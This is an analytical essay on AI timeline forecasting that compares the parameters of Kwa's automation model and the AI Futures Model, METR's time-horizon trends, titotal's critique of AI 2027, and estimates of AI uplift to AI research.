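| Labour's share, α ÷ (α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 | Modest |
| Combined returns, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 | Modest |
| Growth in software efficiency in January 2026 | 5x a year | No range given |
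| Staff | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year | No range given |
| Computing power | Grows 2.6x a year until 2029, then ever more slowly | No range given |

The median for 99% automation is 2032, though METR's note gives it as late 2032 in the introduction and mid-2032 further down. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the project and doesn't put much weight on the exact dates. The discrepancy is therefore harmless, but the note is too imprecise to settle a disagreement of a few months.

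### Why two of the eight dominate

A rough calculation shows the effect of automation slowness. On the scale that the S-shaped curve uses, the natural logarithm of the odds, it is about 5.1 units from 37.5% automation (the middle of Kwa's range for January 2026) to 99%. Each unit requires effective compute to grow by a factor of e^(1/v). If effective compute keeps growing 13x a year, then

years to 99% = (1/v) × 5.1 ÷ ln 13.

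This gives three years at the fast end of Kwa's range and more than eight at the slow end. In the middle it gives September 2031, about a year before his median, partly because the calculation ignores the slower growth in computing power after 2029. The starting share matters less, since starting from 25% instead of 50% in the same formula adds only about 15 months.

Diminishing returns matter because software improves so much. In most of Kwa's simulations, software is at least 1,000 times as efficient by 2035 as at the start of 2026. To keep improving at the same rate after a thousandfold gain, a company needs about eight times as much research output if β is 0.3, and 1,000 times as much if β is 1. Research output in the simulations grows by a factor of 300 to 3,000 by 2035. That is far more than enough to speed up progress if β is 0.3, but it may only just maintain the rate if β is 1.

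Labour's share barely matters, even though the model is about AI taking over labour. Kwa's explanation is that labour and computing power are both growing quickly, and if two inputs grow at the same rate, it makes no difference which one gets more weight. In a run that reaches 99% in mid-2032, hiring and automation together would multiply effective labour by roughly 700, and computing power would grow nearly 200x. With combined returns of 0.9, research output grows about 130x if labour's share is at the bottom of Kwa's range and about 170x if it is at the top. That difference is small over six and a half years, but it would be larger if one input stalled while the other kept growing.

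Kwa concludes that a date after 2036 would need both high automation slowness (1/v) and high β. Setting β to 0.9 while everything else varies gives a median of only 2034. But his results put the median in 2036 once 1/v exceeds 3.6, and his range extends to 4.2, so very slow automation could apparently produce a date after 2036 on its own. If his distribution peaks in the middle of the range, there is about a 10% chance that 1/v exceeds 3.6.

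Kwa's ranges also include a small disagreement of the kind the crux test is for. Another researcher, David Rein, would put automation slowness (1/v) between 2.1 and 4.2. The middle of his range is 0.3 higher than Kwa's, which makes the date about seven months later by the rough formula. Kwa and Rein share most of the uncertainty about automation slowness.

The last three rows of the table deserve scrutiny because a parameter with no range gets no bar or curve, however much it matters. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will give superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless governments or companies deliberately slow AI or progress hits a wall. By a wall he means that growth in computing power and staff slows around 2030, no one finds a better architecture, and AI companies run out of useful new things to spend resources on. Someone who expects that wall disagrees with him about the paths for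 staff and computing power, and perhaps about the growth of software too, but his sensitivity analysis doesn't show that disagreement.

### The sliders in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project did its own sensitivity analysis and found that some of the 33 parameters matter much more than others. The five main sliders on its website control the most influential ones. These sliders cover both when the AC arrives and what happens afterward. In the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, three of them stand out for the arrival date: the current doubling time of the time horizon, how much easier each doubling is than the last, and the time horizon that an AC needs.

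In reply to a question from Kwa, one of the model's authors tried changing these parameters. Making each doubling only 1% easier than the last delayed the AC to January 2040. Undoing that change and lengthening the doubling time to 9.5 months delayed it to December 2039. The required time horizon had less effect. Raising it to the slider's maximum did not delay the AC to 2040, and the AC moved to July 2038 only when the author also made each doubling just 5% easier than the last.

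The author had expected these parameters to be interchangeable because they only set the level of effective compute that an AC requires. Two forecasters could therefore choose different values for all three and still get the same required level, in which case their argument about time horizons would not affect the date. They should compare the levels their values imply before discussing the three parameters separately.

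The two models are more similar than their parameter lists suggest. Automation slowness in Kwa's model and the three sliders in the larger one have much the same function. They set how much more effective compute it will take to automate the remaining work. Kwa left out time horizons because he considered them too poorly defined to determine how much the trend is speeding up, and he hoped that uplift measurements would give a narrower range.

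Diminishing returns, the other leading parameter in Kwa's model, is not among the three. The milestones may explain some of this, since 99% automation of AI research is further off than full automation of coding, which gives diminishing returns more time to build up. Rankings can certainly change with the output, so a list of crux parameters is only reliable for the milestone it was made for. For the time from the AC to superintelligence (AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks), Kwa's summary of the AI Futures sensitivity analysis lists a different leading parameter, how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows.

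### Looking for questions instead of parameters

These methods all need a model that both sides accept. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find cruxes without one. Its study concerned existential risk, not arrival dates, so its results apply here only by analogy. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024) describes how 22 people spent eight weeks in 2023 considering the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. Eleven were sceptics, mostly superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records). The other eleven were specialists worried about AI.

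The participants looked for short-term questions whose answers would change their minds. Most of these questions would have an answer by 2030. For each question, a participant estimated the chance of a yes and gave two further forecasts of catastrophe, one assuming a yes and one assuming a no. Like a conditional median curve, the difference between those two forecasts shows how much the person's conclusion depends on the answer, but it requires no equations.

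The best questions explained little of the disagreement. One of the strongest was about tests of AI autonomy by ARC Evals, the group now called METR. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%. The discussions also did little to bring the groups together. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments from the project. Of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts, three attributed this to new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

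This happened even though the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31, and both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well. They disagreed about longer-term matters, including how long it would take AI to far surpass humans, and about how quickly the world usually changes. Their median forecasts for a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years were much closer, at 30% and 40%.

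Arithmetic explains part of the small effect. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a fairly informative question with two people who put the risk at 25% and 1%, and who both see a 20% chance of a yes. A yes would move them to 6.2% and 3.4%, nearly ending the disagreement. But a no is four times as likely, and it would widen the gap by moving them to 29.7% and 0.4%. On average, the gap stays at 24 points. The average gap stays the same for any question if the two people agree on the chance of each answer and the same person's forecast remains higher whatever the answer is. For them to expect a question to bring them closer, they need to disagree about the likely answer, and the answer needs to affect their forecasts. The crux test sets the same two conditions for a parameter.

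Arrival dates should be easier to handle in this way than risks in 2100, because evidence comes in before the forecast period ends. If two people both put uplift at 2x today, but one thinks the gain above 1x doubles every four months and the other every six, they will expect 9x and 5x a year from now. If someone then measures uplift well enough to tell those figures apart, at least one of the two people will have to reconsider.

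## Disputed values for the growth of AI task length

To estimate a date for the AC from METR's time horizons, a forecaster needs the current doubling time, the horizon an AC would require, and an assumption about whether later doublings get faster. METR's data narrow the doubling time to a range of a few months. Forecasters disagree much more about the other two, which rest mostly on judgment.

| Parameter | Optimistic setting | Pessimistic setting |
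|---|---|---|
| Current doubling time | 4 months (Kokotajlo, April 2026) | 7 months (METR's trend for 2019 to 2025) |
| Horizon an AC needs, at 80% success | 1 year (Kokotajlo) | 125 years (Lifland) |
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.92 (Lifland's median, December 2025) | 1 (METR's exponential trend) |

### The current doubling time

The estimated doubling time of AI task length depends on the years measured. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) cites a doubling time of 7 months for METR's tasks over 2019 to 2025, but 3.5 months from 2024 onward, though the latter estimate is based on few models. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software fixes, the doubling time was 2.5 months. The forecasters chose 4.5 months to balance the more robust long-term trends against the faster recent ones. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) also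 reports faster recent growth, with doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

By December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland had lengthened their median estimate of the doubling time to 5.5 months. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his to 4 months and Lifland cut his to 4.5. The AI Futures Project explained that new models had kept up the fast pace, that the two forecasters had examined the existing data more closely, and that METR had revised its task suite. The revision lowered METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, while its estimate for the whole period since 2019 stayed at about 196 days.

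The main argument for a longer doubling time is that the recent pace can't last. In 2024, companies began to use much more computing power for reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding successful attempts. Kokotajlo argued in December that they could not keep increasing that amount so fast once reinforcement learning took up most of their training compute. *METR time horizons now 10x year* (2026) makes the same argument. It estimates that horizons are growing tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts that a slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027. Those rates correspond to doublings of 3.6 and 7.6 months, so someone who expects the old pace to return should use a doubling time about twice as long as someone who doesn't.

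### The horizon an AC needs

Kokotajlo's requirement was three years until Opus 4.6 impressed him enough to lower it to one. Lifland's is 125 years.

Forecasters already disagreed widely in the 2025 model about the task horizon needed for a superhuman coder. Lifland required 10 years and his co-forecaster Nikola Jurkovic required six weeks. Lifland's figure has since risen more than tenfold, although the AC is a weaker milestone. This may be partly because the old model added time separately for the AI to become fast and cheap, whereas the newer one counts a task as done only if the AI finishes as quickly as a typical human at the company and uses no more than its share of the computing power. METR imposes neither condition, so a horizon of one year on METR's definition could be less than one year on Lifland's.

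A better reason to require a long task length is that METR's tasks are easier than real work of the same length. METR describes them as self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a computer can check. The people it times know little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours. In follow-up work, METR found that AIs performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. A forecaster who thinks the gap between benchmark tasks and real work is wide will want an AI to manage benchmark tasks that take people many years before trusting it with a company's code.

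Task length would have to double about seven times to grow from one year to 125 years. This would take about 31 months if every doubling took 4.5 months, but much less if doublings were speeding up.

### Why the shape of the curve dominates

Let d be the current doubling time and q the length of each doubling relative to the last. The AI Futures authors call q the doubling difficulty growth factor. The time needed for n doublings is

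d + dq + dq² + … + dqⁿ⁻¹ = d(1 − qⁿ) ÷ (1 − q).

If q is below 1, qⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the total time approaches d ÷ (1 − q). With d = 4.5 months and q = 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, which means the AI's success rate is at or above the chosen level on tasks of any length. If q is 1, growth is exponential, n doublings take n × d months, and the horizon never becomes infinite.

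If the horizon is one hour today, eighteen doublings would raise it to about 131 working years of 2,000 hours each, close to Lifland's requirement. The waits below assume a current doubling time of 4.5 months.

| q | Length of the 18th doubling | Months for 18 doublings | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.8 months | 38 | 45 |
| 0.92 | 1.1 months | 44 | 56 |
| 0.95 | 1.9 months | 54 | 90 |
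| 0.99 | 3.8 months | 74 | 450 |
| 1.00 | 4.5 months | 81 | Never |
| 1.05 | 10.3 months | 127 | Never |

Small differences in q compound over 18 doublings. The last doubling takes about three weeks at q = 0.9 and most of a year at q = 1.05, and the total wait is more than three times as long at the higher value. Few people could say from experience which of those values is right. Changing d changes the whole wait in proportion, so going from 4.5 months to 7 multiplies every entry by about 1.6.

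The AI Futures Model applies the same rule to effective compute instead of months. If the next doubling of the horizon takes a certain number of tenfold increases in effective compute, the one after takes q times as many. This makes late dates even later, because computing power and staff grow more slowly in later years, so each tenfold increase takes longer. That probably explains why the AC date moved all the way to January 2040 when one author made each doubling only 1% easier than the last.

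Past data do little to settle q. AI 2027's forecast started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025, which is eight doublings up from 3.5 seconds. If each doubling took 0.9 times as long as the one before (q = 0.9) and doublings took 4.5 months by 2025, those eight took just under 60 months. If every doubling took 7.5 months, METR's long-run figure for 80% horizons, they took 60. Both curves therefore rise from 3.5 seconds in early 2020 to 15 minutes in early 2025, and they reach any horizon in between within about six and a half months of each other. After another 45 months, the q = 0.9 curve gives an infinite horizon and the constant-rate curve gives 16 hours.

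METR tested other curves and found that an exponential fitted the task lengths of models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola. In a simple hyperbola, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so q is 0.5. The result therefore doesn't rule out a q of 0.9, where each doubling takes 90% as long as the last.

### How far the published dates moved

Several people have run the AI Futures Model with different shapes.

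| Run | Growth in time horizons | AC date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | His own settings, with doublings getting easier | About 2029 |
| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | Exponential, other parameters unchanged | 2034 |
| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | Exponential, doubling every 4 months | 2030 |
| Kwa, February 2026 | A range of values for q | 2028 to 2049 |

The four results in this table don't measure a single effect, because the other parameters differ between them. The five-year delay that the AI Futures Project reports for Kokotajlo starts from his own parameters, which then included a required horizon of three years. The 21-year range in METR's note comes from Kwa, who doesn't list the other settings. In a later exchange, he identified 2049 as the date for q = 1 and contrasted it with Lifland's 125-year requirement. With q also set to 1, one of the model's authors got 2035 using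 his own parameters, and a forum user got 2042. With an exponential trend, the same model can therefore give dates from 2034 to 2049, depending on the other parameters.

Kokotajlo's 2030 date assumes a constant doubling time of 4 months, whereas his usual settings have a current doubling time of 5.5 months that shortens over time. Switching to an exponential alone delays the AC date by five years, and the shorter doubling time recovers four of them. Someone who believes in a fast exponential and someone who believes in a slower trend that speeds up could therefore give nearly the same AC date, and they might not notice that they disagree about q.

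Kokotajlo was unsure whether he should have left the other parameters unchanged. Changing the curve changed how he interpreted long horizons, so he might also have wanted a different requirement for the AC. Changing one parameter at a time can leave a forecaster with a combination of values they would never choose.

### Titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the model behind AI 2027. In that model, Lifland gave exponential growth in task length and faster growth a 45% chance each, and slower growth 10%. Jurkovic's figures were similar. For the faster case, the model always used q = 0.9.

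Titotal objected mainly to this curve. The date when it reaches an infinite horizon depends only on d and q, not on the starting horizon. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model still gave a median of 2035 for the superhuman coder, with the most likely date in mid-2026. Titotal thought a curve that behaves so oddly needed strong evidence or a strong theory behind it, and found neither.

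The model also understated uncertainty by fixing q at 0.9 and the starting horizon at 15 minutes while drawing many other parameters at random. METR's estimates had wide error bars, and q was among the most influential parameters in the model, so the simulations left out some of the disagreement about the forecast. Lifland added uncertainty about q in an update around the time of the critique.

METR had 11 data points, and titotal counted at least six parameters in even a simplified version of the model. To show how little could be concluded from the data, titotal fitted two curves with three parameters each. Both matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Six further curves, each with a plausible reason for ignoring some of the data, put the arrival of a superhuman coder anywhere from within a year to never. Titotal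 endorsed none of them and declined to give a forecast.

### What the authors conceded

The AI Futures Project gave its full answer in December 2025, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. It acknowledged a bug in how its code estimated AI's help with research. Fixing the bug delayed the forecast arrival of a superhuman coder by about nine months. Together with corrections from another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the project's own, this fix moved the median under Lifland's parameters from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

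They also agreed that many curves fit the data, that the recent speed-up was weak evidence for faster-than-exponential growth, and that their original reasoning about the curve was underdeveloped. But after more thought, they decided that 45% had been too low. By August 2026, Lifland put about 90% on faster-than-exponential growth, as he explained in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*.

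They have a good answer to the nanosecond example. If doublings get easier as horizons grow, they must have been harder at shorter horizons, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the starting doubling time. With q = 0.9 and a doubling time of 4.5 months at 15 minutes, the doubling time at 15 nanoseconds would be about 16 years. The Reddit user's test lowered the starting horizon but kept a doubling time that no longer made sense with it.

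The reply is weaker on evidence. With the bug fixed, the faster-than-exponential curve matched past data much better, but the authors admit this was luck, since they hadn't checked the match before publishing. They chose a new median of 0.92 for q partly because 0.7 fitted past data badly and partly because of Lifland's intuitions. The host of the AXRP interview asked whether someone with different intuitions would be just as justified in putting the infinite horizon in 2045. Lifland said this problem was unavoidable until forecasters found a trend with more agreement about how to extrapolate it.

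### The case for faster-than-exponential growth

Lifland's argument begins with an AI that is better than people at coding tasks of every length. He defines a task's length as the time a human needs to complete it. If the AI succeeds at a high enough rate on every task humans can do, however long, its horizon is infinite. An exponential curve never becomes infinite, so if such an AI is possible with a finite amount of effective compute, growth must eventually become faster than exponential.

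Much depends on measuring task length by how long humans take. If length meant the number of steps, some tasks would always be too hard, and even a very capable AI would have a finite horizon. The AI 2027 forecasters acknowledged a related objection in their original forecast, that METR scores AIs on absolute success rate, not on whether they beat humans. If an AI's success rate keeps falling as tasks get longer, its horizon stays finite even if humans do worse than the AI.

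To test this objection, Lifland imagines human coders sped up 100 times. If they can make 100 independent attempts in the time allowed and recognise a success, a 2% chance per attempt gives an 87% chance overall, which is enough for an 80% horizon. He concludes that an infinite horizon is likely but not certain. The example works best for programs that are easy to test. On a ten-year project where nobody knows until the end whether the design was right, recognising a success might be the hard part.

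Even if the argument is sound, it concerns only where the curve ends up, so growth could stay close to exponential for many more doublings and then accelerate sharply. Lifland considers such a sudden change unlikely, and he has a separate reason to expect doublings to get easier along the way. Going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks means learning many unrelated facts and tricks, whereas going from 1,000 years to 2,000 depends mostly on planning, dividing up the work and catching mistakes, and improving any of these helps with nearly every long task. Titotal suspected that doublings would get harder for language models, because they learn from examples and the world contains far more worked examples of short tasks than of long ones.

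Lifland used his intuition to estimate how hard various doublings would be, then calculated what his estimates implied for q. He expected the effect to become substantial somewhere between tasks that take weeks and tasks that take months. His estimates implied that the model's curve bends too much at short horizons relative to long ones, but he kept the formula because he found no better one that was equally simple. A single value of q therefore represents his view only roughly. He seems to expect a value closer to 1 for short tasks and a lower value for very long ones.

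Fithian's re-analysis is consistent with that picture. It finds that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AIs, while outside that range difficulty rises almost linearly with each doubling of human time. Some of the horizon's past growth may therefore have come from crossing the range where difficulty barely changes. Beyond 30 minutes, there is no sign that doublings get easier. But most tasks in the data are much shorter than the weeks or months at which Lifland expects that effect to matter, so the data can't refute his view.

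### Kwa's argument from uplift

Kwa, who distrusts time horizons as a guide to q, argued in a 2026 discussion of his model that uplift is already evidence against the slowest automation curves. If AI gave coders a 1.6x uplift at the start of that year, it had automated 37.5% of the work by the simple rule used earlier. If it had automated at most 20% a year before, automation rose by at least about 0.88 on the log-odds scale, where the S-shaped automation curve becomes a straight line. Time horizons grew roughly eightfold over the same year.

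Getting from 37.5% to 95% requires a further rise of 3.46, which takes almost four more eightfold increases, or about 3,700x in total. Kwa puts the resulting horizon at 14 years. He treats 95% automation of AI research in his model as roughly equivalent to full automation of coding in the AI Futures Model. On that basis, the AC would need a horizon of 14 years instead of Lifland's 125, and Kwa expects it before about 2045 even if q is exactly 1.

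The argument doesn't show that doublings are getting easier. It makes a slow curve less important by reducing how far the horizon has to grow. It also depends heavily on small differences in uplift, as one can check by changing the inputs:

| Uplift at the start of 2025 | Uplift at the start of 2026 | Horizon needed for 95% automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25x | 1.6x | 14 years |
| 1.25x | 1.8x | About 1 year |
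| 1.33x | 1.6x | Nearly 800 years |

Kwa took the 1.6x from the AI Futures Project's website, and one of the model's authors told him it should have been 1.8x. That correction alone would lower the requirement to Kokotajlo's figure, but a slightly higher uplift in 2025 would push it far beyond Lifland's. Kwa acknowledged that there were no hard data on uplift yet, and the author doubted that uplift would narrow the range much until there were. They agreed that uplift could plausibly become the better guide by the end of 2026.

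The evidence since then favours Kwa's premise that automation is rising steeply. In November 2026 METR's pilot found that researchers with Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as those with Opus 4.6. Another METR study from that month, summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3x to 3x). Neither result gives the missing figure for early 2025, so the 14 years remains a rough guess. Still, automation would now have to slow a great deal from its recent pace for AC to arrive in the late 2040s, and a forecaster who gives such a date should explain why it would.

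### The measured trend up to late 2026

METR's measurements began to reach the limits of its tasks early in 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, compared with about five hours for Opus 4.5. In January she had guessed that the best model at the end of the year would reach 24 hours, but by March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

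The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans more than three and a half doublings, or about 16 months of progress at 4.5 months per doubling. Cotra attributes the wide interval to the shortage of very long tasks with measured human times. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that even the expanded suite was nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of it. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

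These limits make the dispute over q harder to settle, because a curve with q = 0.9 and an exponential are easiest to tell apart at long horizons, where tasks cost the most to build and to time.

On 20 November 2026, METR released an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment. METR asked AIs to design new evaluations, but its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The AIs also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

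Someone who thinks an AC must decide what to build, as well as build it, can cite those failures as a reason to keep the required horizon high. The AI Futures Model defines q in terms of effective compute, but the chart plots horizons against calendar time, so the continued exponential doesn't determine q. If effective compute has been growing faster than before, a straight line on the chart could even mean that each doubling of the horizon now takes more growth in effective compute.

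ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, or five months at the current pace, much less than the seven doublings between Kokotajlo's requirement and Lifland's.

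METR's estimate of the doubling time may also be too long. Kokotajlo noted in December 2025 that METR seemed to have used more skilled people to time its longer tasks. If so, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and horizons would have grown faster than METR's chart suggests. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

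## Disputed values for the effect of AI on AI research

Forecasters who agree about task length can still disagree about how much AI speeds up AI research. The speedup depends on four numbers: how much AI speeds up research today, how fast automation increases as AI becomes more capable, how quickly research gets harder, and how fast computing power grows.

### Present uplift

Today's uplift had the longest bar in the chart for the simple uplift formula, because halving today's gain adds one doubling time to the wait for the AC. With Kokotajlo's other values, an uplift of 1.7x puts the AC 24 months away. Lowering the uplift from 1.2x to 1.04x adds almost a year, though few engineers could tell a 4% speed-up from a 20% one while working.

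METR got those two low figures from an experiment that began in August 2025. It paid 57 experienced open-source developers to work on their own projects. The developers listed their tasks in advance, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut the time per task by 18% (a 1.2x uplift) for the ten developers who had taken part in an earlier study and by 4% (1.04x) for the 47 new ones. Neither result rules out zero effect, and the interval for the first group runs from about 0.9x to 1.6x.

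METR thinks the true effect was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One held back tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, which are the tasks where AI gives the most uplift. Other developers refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

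The 4x figure comes from estimates by Anthropic's own staff. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the technical report published with the model in April 2026, gives a geometric mean of about 4x compared with having no AI. *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay from June, adds that the company polled 130 people on its research teams in March and thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. People are bad at this kind of estimate. In METR's first experiment, in early 2025, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found it weak evidence about risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

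Some of the gap comes from whether people count the speed of tasks or the value of the work. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked how much AI increased each. The median answer was 3x for speed but between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the wording. A researcher who has AI build a dashboard in an hour instead of two days saves a lot of time, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier experiment. Estimates based on logs of real use have a similar problem. METR (2026) used 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions to estimate time savings for seven of its staff, got figures from 1.5x to 13x, and treated them as a soft upper bound on uplift.

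Greenblatt's estimate falls between the experiment and the poll. The AI Futures Project cites his private figure of 1.7x for all AI research labour. In April, when his guess was 1.55x for all labour and 1.75x for engineering, he explained his reasoning in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He suspected that Anthropic employees who had thought carefully about the question would answer closer to 1.5x than 4x.

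| Estimate | AI in use | What it measures | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's experiment | Late 2025 | Time per task, open-source developers | 1.04x to 1.2x |
| METR's survey | Early 2026 | Value of work, technical workers | 1.4x to 2x |
| Greenblatt's private estimate | 2026 | All AI research labour | 1.7x |
| Anthropic's poll | March 2026 | Output, as its research staff judge it | 4x |

If METR's 1.2x describes November 2025 and the gain over 1x has doubled every five months since, uplift would have reached 1.7x by August 2026, so a forecaster who enters 1.2x for August leaves out nine months of progress. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2x for coding looks reasonable by comparison, because the lower estimates are out of date for an AI company and the higher one requires a very generous reading of the poll.

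Greenblatt wrote that if he came to believe in a true 4x for all labour, his median for the AC would move from four years away to about 1.3. That shift of about 2.7 years is far more than the formula gives. Going from 1.55x to 4x is about two and a half doublings of the gain, which take about a year at Kokotajlo's pace. Greenblatt may have assumed a much slower pace of around 13 months per doubling, or he may have meant that such a surprise would also change his other parameters. He did say that most of the change would come from finding AI further along than he had thought, and little from faster progress afterwards.

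### From faster coding to faster progress

Coding uplift, labour uplift and faster overall progress are different quantities, and the first is usually the largest. Suppose a project takes a researcher 40 hours, half of them spent coding. If AI makes coding four times as fast, the coding takes 5 hours instead of 20 and the project takes 25, a labour uplift of 1.6x. Even instant coding would leave 20 hours of other work, so the labour uplift could not exceed 2x (Amdahl's law).

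Labour is only one input to research. Greenblatt's rough formula for the other main input is

speed of software research = (labour uplift)^0.55 × (growth in computing power for experiments)^0.45.

With the same computers, a labour uplift of 1.6x makes software research 1.3 times as fast. Greenblatt also attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which faster research doesn't directly help. Overall progress is then about 1.2 times as fast (⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓). An engineer who reports 4x and a manager who reports 1.2x could both be right about the same company, because they may be measuring different things.

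Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible. That range matters a great deal:

| Labour exponent | Overall progress at 4x labour uplift | Labour uplift needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3x | 21x |
| 0.55 | 1.8x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 2.1x | 3.7x |

Anthropic estimated that its staff would need roughly ten times the uplift they reported, or about 40x, before overall progress doubled. In Greenblatt's formula, this estimate implies a labour exponent of about 0.25, which is below even his low value. Greenblatt was very sceptical of Anthropic's claim, and understood the AI Futures model to require an uplift of about 8x for the same doubling.

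"Labour uplift" also has several meanings. Greenblatt asks how much faster everyone would have to work, without AI, for the company to do equally well. One could instead ask how many times more staff the company would need, which gives a larger number for the same benefit because adding staff helps less than speeding up existing staff. One could also ask how long last week's work would have taken without AI, but this counts work that nobody would have done before AI. A forecaster who uses the answer to one of these questions for another can easily move the forecast AC date by months.

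Kwa (2026) tried to avoid relying on opinions by starting from the amount of code merged. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If coding used to be half of a researcher's job, and code combines with other work in the same way as labour combines with computing power in Greenblatt's formula, output per researcher rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.8x. Kwa lowered this to between 2.3x and 2.7x to allow for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code. His central estimate is about 2.5x from coding agents alone, though he notes that others at METR disagree.

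This is more than the 2x limit in the 40-hour example because Kwa lets researchers change how they work. If every project needed a fixed mix of code and other work, faster coding could at most double the number of projects, and so the amount of code. If the amount of code rises eightfold, people are probably using code in place of other work or writing a lot of code that has little value. Kwa's colleagues do write some low-value code, such as a tool that draws a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks. AI also tends to use more lines for the same job. If it uses 1.83 times as many, the central figure from some rather noisy METR data, Kwa's range falls to between 1.8x and 2.1x.

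### How fast automation rises with capability

The slope of the automation curve determines how long it takes to get from today's uplift to the AC's. Kokotajlo expresses it as the doubling time of the gain from AI, and Kwa as automation slowness, 1/v. These are closely related. Under the simple rule that automated tasks take no time, uplift is 1 ÷ (1 − f), where f is the automated share. Subtracting one gives f ÷ (1 − f), which is the odds that a task is automated. Kwa's S-shaped curve makes those odds grow by a factor of e each time effective compute grows by e^(1/v). If effective compute grows 13x a year, as he assumes for early 2026, then

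doubling time of the gain in months = 12 × ln 2 × (1/v) ÷ ln 13 ≈ 3.2 × (1/v).

This allows a direct comparison between forecasts that seem to use different parameters.

| Basis | Doubling time of the gain | Automation slowness, 1/v | Time from 2x to 20x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff surveys, corrected | 3.5 months | 1.1 | 15 months |
| Kokotajlo's median | 5 months | 1.5 | 21 months |
| METR's survey, March 2025 to March 2026 | 6.9 months | 2.1 | 29 months |
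| Middle of Kwa's range | 9.2 months | 2.85 | 39 months |
| Slow end of Kwa's range | 13.6 months | 4.2 | 58 months |

Kokotajlo's median is at the fast end of Kwa's range. They may disagree by less than this suggests, because Kwa's curve covers all AI research while Kokotajlo's covers only coding, which may well be automated sooner. Still, someone who switched from one model to the other without this conversion could add a year and a half to the timeline and attribute the change to the model's structure.

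Anthropic's staff surveys imply the fastest growth, but they polled different people at different times. The first figure, 1.25x in September 2025, was a median among 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the last was a geometric mean from a wider poll. In between, Anthropic researchers gave a median of 2x in February 2026, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. Todd finds the growth rapid but doubts the absolute size. Greenblatt's estimates for engineering, in *My picture of the present in AI*, rose from 1.4x at the start of 2026 to about 1.6x in April, which means the gain above 1x was doubling roughly every five months.

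Respondents to METR's survey forecast slower growth. They thought AI had raised the value of their work by 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x a year later, but they expected only 2.5x by March 2027. At that rate, the gain over 1x would take 20 months to double, and getting from 2x to 20x would take more than seven years. Most of them probably weren't thinking in terms of exponential growth, so their view of the past year deserves more weight than their forecast.

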